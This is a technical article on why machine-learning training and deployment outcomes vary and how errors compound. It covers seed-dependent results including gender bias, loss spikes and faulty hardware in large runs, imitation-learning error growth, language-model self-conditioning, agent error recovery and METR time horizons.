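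Larger models do not always give more similar results across seeds. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, while the wrong one depends only on word order. With 80 seeds and a training set that mostly favoured the correct rule, models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that separate the rules. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The deeper models applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied. The six-layer models mostly ended at one extreme or the other, unlike the two-weight model, where any division between a and b can survive.

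A model that lacks an ability at one point in training may also learn it later. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined checkpoints from ten seeds at each of the five sizes in PolyPythias. Certain abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns the task required, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The timing varied with the seed, so two runs can differ at a given step because only one has learned the pattern, and further training may remove the difference. By contrast, a model in the grammar experiment that has settled on the wrong rule already fits the examples, so more of the same training does little to change the rule.

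### Social bias and other safety-relevant behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether the seed affects a model's use of gender stereotypes. They pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each of two tasks. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences were. The researchers compared how similar each model rated a sentence about a profession, such as "a doctor is walking", to a sentence about a woman and to one about a man. They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the actual share of women in the profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although the models performed about equally well on the task.

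In the other task, the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Their accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In both tasks, accuracy was a poor predictor of how strongly a model relied on gender. The group found that both the pre-training seed and the fine-tuning seed mattered, so a developer who fine-tunes a published checkpoint is exposed to random variation from both stages.

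In other measurements, it is less clear whether the differences between seeds are real. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing skin conditions differed in how their accuracy varied with skin type, but the spread was hard to explain by chance for only one of the four skin types tested. Van der Wal and colleagues found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias in PolyPythias, but attribute them more to unreliable tests than to real differences between the models. Deciding between these explanations would require a check like Jordan's, to see whether a seed that looks biased on one half of a test also looks biased on the other.

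These studies did not measure whether models refuse harmful requests, or whether fine-tuning on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour. We cannot estimate how much those behaviours vary between seeds from the spreads for gender bias. But the same mechanism could apply wherever the training examples fit both the intended behaviour and a harmful alternative, and average accuracy would not reveal it.

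Detecting rare outcomes also requires many runs. If one seed in 20 produces a certain behaviour, there is a 60% chance that none of ten runs will show it. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten seeds per size, as in PolyPythias, are enough to estimate a typical spread but not to rule out an uncommon failure.

### What a comparison of finished models leaves out

Two finished models that give different answers may have started to differ at the first update or halfway through training. Saved checkpoints help narrow down when this happened, but a difference can arise long before it becomes visible in them. In the two failed PolyPythias runs, the weight statistics began to differ from those of the other runs long before the test scores fell. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final score reliably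 from these statistics.

Repeated runs also cannot divide the final variation among its sources. Jordan varied only the starting weights in 4,000 runs of 64 epochs and measured a standard deviation of 0.158 points in accuracy. Varying the data order and image alterations as well gave 0.160. If the sources contributed separate amounts, holding two of them fixed should have reduced the spread noticeably, as it did after four epochs, when it fell from 0.45 to 0.38. In long training, any one source is enough to produce nearly the full spread, as a one-bit change was.

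The choice of measure can also affect whether runs seem to converge. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, trained small networks to tell two CIFAR-10 categories apart, with 100 networks for each of several sources of randomness. Two networks with similar accuracy could have clearly different patterns of confidence across the test images. Over 50 epochs of training, the networks' patterns kept moving closer to that of the group's combined prediction, even after accuracy had mostly stopped improving.

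## Records of large training runs: loss spikes and faulty arithmetic

Most developers can't afford to repeat a large training run, but they log its loss at every step. The clearest sign in these logs that a perturbation has grown is a loss spike, a sudden jump in a loss that was otherwise falling. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a university team that trained six language models and published the logs, counts a spike when the loss exceeds its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation.

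Two spikes in the team's largest model, which had 375 billion weights, had different outcomes. In one, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued as before. In the other, it rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, so the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 41% to 0.5%. The loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still too high more than 400 steps after the spike began, when the team abandoned that branch and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

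Some runs recover from loss spikes without help, but others don't. *BioMatrix* (2026) reports that the loss of a biological language model returned to its earlier path within a few steps of every spike, and that checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike did about equally well on held-out data. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes jumps after which the loss stayed high however long training continued. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which sometimes pushed test scores close to random guessing.

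### The same batches from another checkpoint

The best-known early record comes from PaLM, Google's 2022 language model with 540 billion weights. *COPUS* (2026) reports that PaLM's engineers saw about 20 spikes, and each time went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had triggered the spike. *ZClip* (2025) puts the amount skipped at several hundred batches.

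The PaLM team tested whether bad data caused the spikes by replaying the same batches from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, conclude from this that problematic examples alone cannot explain spikes. A batch causes a spike only when the model or optimiser is already in a vulnerable state.

Later records fit this account. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) found many long repeated sequences in the batches where its models spiked. But a sequence that caused a spike in one run might not cause one in a smaller model or after the data was reshuffled. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the loss jumped to about 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. After a rollback to step 196,000, training passed the same point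 without a spike. If the batches were the same, only arithmetic noise could have caused the different outcome.

Skipping data therefore removes the trigger but leaves the vulnerable state in place. Chen and colleagues skipped the triggering batches in small models and also restored the optimiser's earlier state, but this only delayed the next spike.

### How Adam takes an oversized step

Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's recent gradients were. Without momentum, its rule is

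v(t) = β · v(t−1) + (1 − β) · g(t)²

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t) / √v(t)

where g is the gradient and β, usually written β₂, sets how long the estimate remembers. If the gradients keep the same size, √v matches it and each update moves the weight by about η. Now suppose the gradients have been around 0.01 for a long time, and one of size 1 arrives. With β = 0.999, √v rises only to 0.033, so the weight moves by 30η. With β = 0.95 it moves by about 4.5η.

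*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that spikes can also arise without any surprising gradient, using the loss ½w². The gradient is w, so each update multiplies the deviation by r = 1 − η/√v. As training approaches the minimum, the gradients shrink and so does √v. Once √v falls below η/2, r is below −1 and the deviation grows. At first its gradients are too small to raise v, so v keeps falling and the next steps become even larger.

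In one run, with β = 0.99 and momentum, the spike began at step 782 and v kept falling until step 845. At that rate of decay, the effective step size grew by another 37%. Then the gradients became large enough to raise v, the steps shrank, and the loss came down again. With β = 0.5 and less momentum, v kept pace with the gradients and the loss only oscillated slightly. Because the curvature is constant in this example, the instability comes entirely from the optimiser, unlike at the edge of stability.

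Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in a transformer with about 10 million weights. All seven of its spikes coincided with periods when the curvature along the gradient, after Adam's rescaling, stayed above the stability limit. In a model with 187 million weights, lowering β made spikes rarer. However, their proof covers only a single weight, and the curvature measurements were impractical for them in much larger models. The K2-Horizon models all used β = 0.95 and still had spikes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes which mechanism causes spikes in large runs as an open problem.

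### Scores that grow too large

Another mechanism comes from the transformer architecture. A transformer calculates how much to draw on each earlier token by multiplying the current token's "query" vector by the earlier token's "key" vector. It then converts the resulting attention scores into shares that sum to 1. If two tokens score 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27%. If the queries and keys grow until the scores are 20 and 10, the first token's share rises to 99.995%.

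At that point, a small change in the scores has less than 1/4,000 of its earlier effect on the shares. If the model is attending to the wrong token, the gradient that would correct it has almost vanished. But a change large enough to reverse the order of the scores switches nearly all the attention to another token. The usual remedy, QK-Norm, rescales queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them, so growing weights no longer inflate the scores.

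Chen and colleagues used QK-Norm in all their runs and still saw failures, which they traced to the last layer. This layer computes a score for every candidate next token. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the prediction, so this is a flat direction. Plain SGD doesn't move the model along it, because the gradients for the different tokens sum to zero. Adam rescales each gradient separately, so its updates no longer sum to zero and the average score drifts.

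The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But between 256 and 512, the common 16-bit format BF16 can represent only even numbers. Scores of 300.4 and 301.3 therefore round to 300 and 302, which increases the difference between them from 0.9 to 2.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens and varied only the precision of the last layer. Models that used BF16 throughout that layer failed first, those that used 32 bits only to store its weights failed later, and those that also calculated in 32 bits stayed stable with all five seeds. Training the layer with SGD and momentum instead of Adam stopped the drift and prevented the failures, even with BF16 calculations. The runs that failed had looked healthy for most of training, and none recovered. However, the peak step size was 0.1, about 700 times that of the largest K2-Horizon model, and Chen and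 colleagues caution that their findings may not fully transfer to larger models under ordinary conditions.

### How far developers have removed spikes

The OLMo 2 team removed every document with 32 or more consecutive repeats of a short sequence and made the training program ignore any that remained. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that this clearly reduced gradient spikes but did not eliminate them, and that it did not affect a slow growth in gradient size. The Ling developers skip an update when they detect a spike and return its data to a later batch, but they still call spikes difficult to eliminate.

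The K2-Horizon logs allow a comparison across sizes. They include the branches the team discarded when it resumed from a checkpoint. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps.

| Weights | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
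| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

Neither model size alone nor the data explains these numbers. The models with 7 and 32 billion weights trained on identical batches in the same order, but the smaller one had nearly five times as many spikes.

The step size probably affects when spikes occur. The smallest model, whose step size shrank during training, had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of the run. The others kept a constant step size after warm-up and had between 43% and 67% of their spikes in that period. *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier model from the same team, also had a shrinking step size, and the vast majority of its spikes came early.

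### Chips that return wrong results

Rounding errors are part of normal operation, but a defective chip can also return a wrong number without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. The harm it can do depends partly on which binary digit is wrong. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) examines this and other factors with simulated faults. In a 32-bit number, flipping the last digit changes the value no more than ordinary rounding does, while flipping the top digit of the exponent turns 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶.

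*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares training on machines with real defects to training on healthy ones, using software that gives identical results when the hardware has no defects. The loss stayed similar, but the weights drifted towards different optima. This drift is not in itself strong evidence of harm, since a harmless one-bit change at the start of training also leads to different weights.

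A normal loss does not rule out corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which studies permanent faults, found that training often looked normal despite the corruption, but that in extreme cases the same class of fault caused sharp spikes and divergence.

An error that causes a large immediate deviation is not necessarily the most harmful. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training proceeds and others bias later updates. An error could persist, for example, in Adam's running estimate v. If the gradient of size 1 in the earlier example were a hardware error, it would inflate v in the same way, and with β = 0.999 the weight's updates would still be about 30% too small 2,300 steps later.

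### Errors that compound from layer to layer

The training program computes a gradient in two passes through the network. The forward pass calculates each layer's output from the previous layer's output, and the backward pass calculates the slope of the loss layer by layer, from the last to the first. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Perturbed Forward-Backward Passes* (Kong, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) analyses SGD when every operation in both passes may add an error.

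If each operation magnifies the errors it receives, the errors grow exponentially with the number of operations, as deviations do over successive unstable updates. Kong and colleagues derive a bound on the gradient error that can grow this way. The bound describes the worst case, and errors would fade if the operations shrank them.

Errors in the forward pass can bias the gradient even if they average zero. Suppose the next operation squares its input, the correct input is 2, and the error is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The result is 9 or 1, which average 5 instead of 4. The backward pass only multiplies and adds slopes, so errors there that average zero still average zero in the final gradient.

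The proof of convergence requires a small enough step size, unbiased batch gradients with limited variance, and limits on how steep the operations are and how fast their slopes change. Without errors, the average squared gradient then falls as 1/√T over T updates. Errors at every step preserve this rate under these conditions:

- Forward errors are at most of order T^(−1/8), about 0.18 for a million updates if we ignore constants.
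- Backward errors are bounded.
- The average error in each pass is at most of order T^(−1/4), or about 0.03.

Kong and colleagues limit how many occasional errors of a fixed size, such as flipped bits, may occur. The second row below adds the condition that the squared gradient is at least a fixed positive multiple of the excess loss, so training can't get stuck above the minimum.

| Rate to preserve | Forward errors | Backward errors that average zero | Other backward errors |
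|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient falls as 1/√T | order √T | order T | order √T |
| Excess loss falls as (log T)/T | a fixed number | order T | a fixed number |

A run of a million updates could therefore tolerate on the order of 1,000 forward errors in the first case. The limits in the second row are stricter because errors more easily disrupt a faster convergence rate. Exceeding those limits slows convergence but does not necessarily prevent it.

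Kong and colleagues tested the theory on a model with ten weights and two successive operations, too few to show compounding over many layers. As predicted, when backward errors averaged zero, the gradient still shrank towards zero with smaller steps. The theorems cover plain SGD and treat a spike as the result of errors inserted from outside. They don't cover the spikes that Adam produces in exact arithmetic.

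### Correction by engineers

When a loss spike subsides by itself, the optimiser has corrected it using the gradient of the loss, but much of the stability in published records comes from something else.

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit before the update. It limits new damage but does not undo a deviation already in the weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small and calm run, reports clipping on 0.16% of steps after the initial phase, plus ten updates skipped after two unusually large gradients. Training the largest K2-Horizon model triggered clipping on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, and the loss still spiked. Adaptive limits may work better. *ZClip* reports that they eliminated spikes in all but the most extreme settings tested.

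Rollback replaces the damaged weights with a saved copy. For *K2-Horizon*, a program checked the loss every 30 minutes and resumed from a checkpoint if the loss was too high for ten consecutive steps and far too high in at least one of them. Near step 200,520 of the first phase, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and got past the problem only after going back to an earlier one. Such repairs can take a long time, and *ZClip* cites a model with 65 billion weights whose spikes added 30 days of training.

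Rollback also changes the evidence on whether spikes correct themselves. In the first phase of training the largest K2-Horizon model, 69% of the spikes occurred on discarded branches. Half of the spikes in the final run lasted four steps or fewer, but the team had already removed many of the longer ones. Some of the discarded branches might have recovered if the team had continued them.

Published records also favor successful runs, because developers usually write a detailed report only when they have a model to release. The K2-V2 and K2-Horizon reports are unusually open about abandoned branches, but those branches belong to runs that ended well. A fair estimate of how often large models recover without intervention would require developers to leave a random sample of spikes alone and to publish failed runs too.

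## Experiments in which a model's outputs become its next inputs

Gradient clipping and rollback protect a model only during training. When a trained model's outputs become its next inputs, a small mistake can lead to a situation that the training data did not contain, where further mistakes are more likely.

### Learning to imitate an expert

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's behaviour. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records what the expert does in each situation and trains the model to predict it. For example, a model might learn to steer a car from recordings of a good driver, who keeps near the middle of the lane. If the model steers slightly wrong, the car moves towards the edge of the road. The recordings rarely show a car there, so the model has not learned to steer back.

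Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a limit on this damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

cost of the model ≤ cost of the expert + e · T²

Here T is the number of steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and e is the model's error rate in the situations the expert encounters. The chance of a first mistake is about e at each step, and one mistake can increase the loss on up to T steps.

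Suppose e is 0.1% and the model gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It would average 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the mistakes. A model that returned to the expert's path after each mistake would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. The bound describes the worst case, but some problems show this quadratic growth.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), collects the expert's corrections in situations the model itself reaches. An initial model learns from recordings of the expert. It then acts, and the expert marks the right action for each situation that arises. The program adds these examples to the data, trains a new model on the whole collection, and repeats. In the driving example, the data soon include cars near the edge of the road, along with the steering that brings them back.

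With enough rounds and data, and under conditions on the training loss, at least one of the resulting models satisfies

cost of the model ≤ cost of the expert + u · e · T + a constant

where e is now the lowest error rate that a single model could achieve across all the situations reached during training. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small number and the extra cost is of order e·T. If even the expert cannot undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger can pass on the expert's ability to recover, but it can't create one.

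### Discrete and continuous actions

Behaviour cloning can sometimes avoid quadratic growth without any new corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each of the expert's actions. The older analysis bounds the error per step and multiplies it by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a run. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss of reward is then of order

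R · log(N) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, N the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the model could learn, and R the largest possible total reward.

If every step can earn a reward of 1, the maximum total reward R equals the number of steps T. Doubling the length of a run then requires twice as many demonstrations to keep the same total loss, whereas the older bound required four times as many. If the total reward has a fixed limit, the length does not affect how many demonstrations are needed. Foster and colleagues tested this on an Atari game and on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. After they adjusted the reward for length, the model's shortfall did not grow with longer runs.

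The theorem assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly and that the model uses the same policy at every step. For experts that act partly at random, growth can again be quadratic.

A model can copy an expert's word or chess move exactly, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance fade exponentially. Their result applies to every method that learns only from recordings of an expert and produces a smooth, deterministic policy.

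The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings. Each has an expert whose reactions keep it steady but would destabilise the other. A model that copies the expert well must therefore make one of the systems unstable, and its small errors then grow. In a simulation of such a system, taking random actions or none caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, and both approaches eventually did better than every trained model.

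Some common techniques in robotics fall outside the theorem's assumptions. With action chunking, the model outputs several actions, such as eight, which are carried out before it receives another observation. A stable system can damp errors during that time. Diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise, also did better than plain behaviour cloning in the simulation.

Another remedy is to collect demonstrations from a wider range of situations. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), which also studies chunking, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a wide enough range limits how much errors compound, even for plain behaviour cloning. Without that range, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential error growth in an unstable system.

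### A smooth loss and an erratic walker

SGD noise can cause the small errors that a rollout amplifies. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert controller for Walker2d over runs of 1,000 steps. They made the problem as easy as they could, with 1,000 demonstrations, no randomness in the expert or the simulated physics, and an imitating network of the same type as the expert. The imitation loss on new data fell smoothly, but the reward for walking varied widely during training, even between checkpoints one update apart.

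Block and colleagues then took a checkpoint that walked well and moved its weights by small amounts along two batch gradients. The loss changed almost linearly, but the reward rose and fell so irregularly that they call the reward landscape fractal.

This can happen in a system described by a single number. Suppose that a deviation stays the same size under the expert's control, while one imperfect copy of the expert multiplies it by 1.01 at each step and another multiplies it by 0.99. Both copies differ from the expert by the same amount, so they have the same imitation loss at a given deviation. Over 1,000 steps, the first copy enlarges a deviation about 21,000 times, and the second shrinks it to 0.004% of its original size. Batch noise that moves the weights between such copies barely affects the loss but can determine whether the robot falls.

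The group tried 278 changes to the training setup across several simulated robots. The swings persisted with other architectures, other network sizes and standard regularisation, which discourages needlessly complex solutions. They also persisted with unlimited data, when every update used new demonstrations. Much larger batches and step sizes that shrank quickly reduced the swings by reducing noise in the weights, but they made training slower or required more computation.

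The most effective remedy was an exponential moving average of the weights:

average(t+1) = (1 − γ) · average(t) + γ · w(t+1)

This method is related to Polyak–Ruppert averaging but gives recent weights more influence. It greatly reduced the swings and did not hurt performance in any of the setups.

The one-weight system from the first section shows why averaging helps. At a step size of 0.1, its weight has a spread of 0.23 around the best value of 3. Suppose a robot falls whenever the weight it uses is more than 0.1 away from 3. With the latest weight, it falls about two thirds of the time. With the moving average at γ = 0.001, it almost never falls, because the average has a spread of about 0.02. Block and colleagues prove a similar result for a reward that drops sharply beyond a certain distance from the best weight.

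This may also explain why Foster and colleagues found no growing shortfall with the same simulated robot. Their theorem concerns a policy that minimises the loss, whereas SGD with large steps keeps moving around the minimum. In Block and colleagues' experiment, the training loss held the weights near the minimum, but the remaining spread, though harmless for a single action, was severely damaging over 1,000 actions.

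The same group trained a language model with 270 million weights on short, simple stories. In one story, a boy and his dog find a ball near a pit. Checkpoints a few updates apart continued it with a fight over the ball, a friendly game, or a frog that brings the ball back out of the pit. The group measured only how much the continuations differed, not whether they got worse.

### The argument that long answers must fail

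A language model writes one token at a time and reads its own earlier tokens as input. In a 2023 debate, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this process dooms such models. He assumed that each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of T tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^T. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) calculates that at 99% accuracy per token, about 37% of 100-token answers would be correct. LeCun was still calling these models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land.

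The formula assumes that errors are independent. LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), Miranda accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet these two assumptions. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adopts the second assumption by measuring error in a way that later tokens can never reduce.

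Suppose instead that a model leaves the right course with probability 0.01 per step and, once off course, returns with probability 0.2 per step. Let p be the probability of being on course. It settles where departures balance returns:

0.01 · p = 0.2 · (1 − p)

This gives p = 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. Each step multiplies any difference from that value by 1 − 0.01 − 0.2 = 0.79, so this is the stable case of the recursion from the first section.

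Some errors are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The last column below is for the case where one error in 20 is permanent and the model can recover from the others as before.

| Steps | On course without recovery | On course if every error is recoverable | On course if one error in 20 is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 59% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 95% | 0.8% |

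Over long tasks, exponential decay therefore returns, at a rate that depends only on permanent errors. The disagreement with LeCun is then mostly about how common those errors are.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* makes a different correction, arguing that only a few key tokens carry much risk of error and that grammar and context make the rest nearly certain. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are always right, the whole answer is correct 82% of the time.

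### Models that see their own mistakes

The recovery model assumes that earlier errors don't make new ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of common words, each with an assigned number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

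Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

The growing length of the input could have caused this decline. To separate the effect of length from the effect of past errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then tested the models at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect with an error-free record, but errors reduced their accuracy too.

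Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how such an effect could compound. If earlier errors raise the later error rate in proportion to a number c, the rate at step t is about e·(1+c)^(t−1), where e is the rate at the first step. With e = 1% and c = 0.05, the error rate would reach 11% by step 50. The formula is a rough approximation with no values fitted to data, and Sinha and colleagues' experiment supports only the direction of the effect.

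Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to seek the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them treat each turn separately. Deleting earlier turns also helped models without thinking mode, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

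These accuracy figures count an addition as correct if it follows from the previous total, even when that total is wrong. An earlier mistake therefore stays in the total (the case r = 1) even if the model makes no further mistakes. A model that only avoids self-conditioning stops amplifying its errors but does not correct them.

### How often systems recover

Some systems show no recovery. *Adversarial Error Correction for Visual Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes an image generator that works in stages, from coarse to fine. Patches of noise inserted at the fourth stage persisted and spread through the later stages as if they were part of the picture.

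Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, have a better chance of correcting their errors because they receive the result of each action. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recordings of agents at work and found 1,403 errors. In one recording, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It detected the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later.

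Agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors in a set of desktop and browser tasks and from 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in the desktop set and three in the web set. On desktop tasks where every model made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%.

A constant recovery probability of 0.2 per step would produce similarly quick recoveries, but it would also repair 99.9% of errors within 30 steps. In the recordings, nearly half of the errors in the desktop set and two thirds of those in the web set remained at the end. Some recordings may have ended too soon to show a recovery, but the pattern suggests that agents fix some errors quickly and others hardly ever. The last column of the table above shows a similar split, with a much smaller share of lasting errors.

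Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the recordings where they recovered from every error. When they recovered from only some errors, they completed it about as often (18.0%) as when they recovered from none (20.6%). This does not prove that recovery caused the success, because easier tasks make both more likely.

After an agent recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. An earlier mistake may therefore help an agent if the record also contains the correction, although some types of error may be easier to fix.

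Smaller models may do worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of its runs on one test of multi-step tasks and 96% on another, and had limited ability to recover.

Training a model on examples of mistakes does not necessarily teach it to recover from its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. Performance hardly improved, because the models' own errors differed from the artificial ones. Models often repeated a mistake even after detecting it. DAgger avoids this mismatch by collecting corrections where the learner goes wrong. Wu and colleagues think reinforcement learning has worked better partly because it also trains a model on its own attempts.

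*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, concludes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and can make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but that the remaining ones are deeper and harder for the model to correct. If so, models could get better at avoiding errors without getting better at recovering from them.

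### How long a task current systems can finish

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task length.

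*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

These results rule out a version of LeCun's argument in which 1% of tokens contain a fatal error. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, the rate of fatal errors is at most about 0.007% per token. The agent may make few errors or correct most of them, and the horizon does not distinguish between the two. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in the horizon to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

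The longest horizons are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving few failures from which to estimate its upper limit. METR also cautions that measurements around 16 hours are noisy.

The time a task takes a person is also a poor substitute for the number of steps in a model's rollout. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

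METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the benchmark implies. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

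Very few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, a limitation that METR lists and Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. This may be the most important limitation for studying compounding errors. In the other tasks, an agent that breaks a program can usually repair it and still succeed. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to work in which one wrong payment or deleted database could not be undone.

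## Reinforcement learning, where noise can become a systematic push

In reinforcement learning, a model's mistakes can change its weights, unlike the mistakes a finished model makes in a rollout. The learning system, or agent, acts, receives rewards for its actions, and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. For example, a program learning a video game plays with its current weights, then trains on the resulting screens and points, so its policy also determines its next training data. This feedback can turn errors that average zero into a steady push in one direction.

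### The best-looking of ten equal actions

Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, and with 100 actions it would be about 2.5. An agent that uses the highest estimate as the value of its best action will therefore tend to overestimate that value, even though each estimate is right on average.

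Q-learning, a standard algorithm, takes such a maximum at every update. It estimates Q, the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state (the agent's current situation). After each action, it moves the estimate towards a target:

target = reward + γ · (highest Q in the next state)

The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Bootstrapping means using one estimate as part of the target for another.

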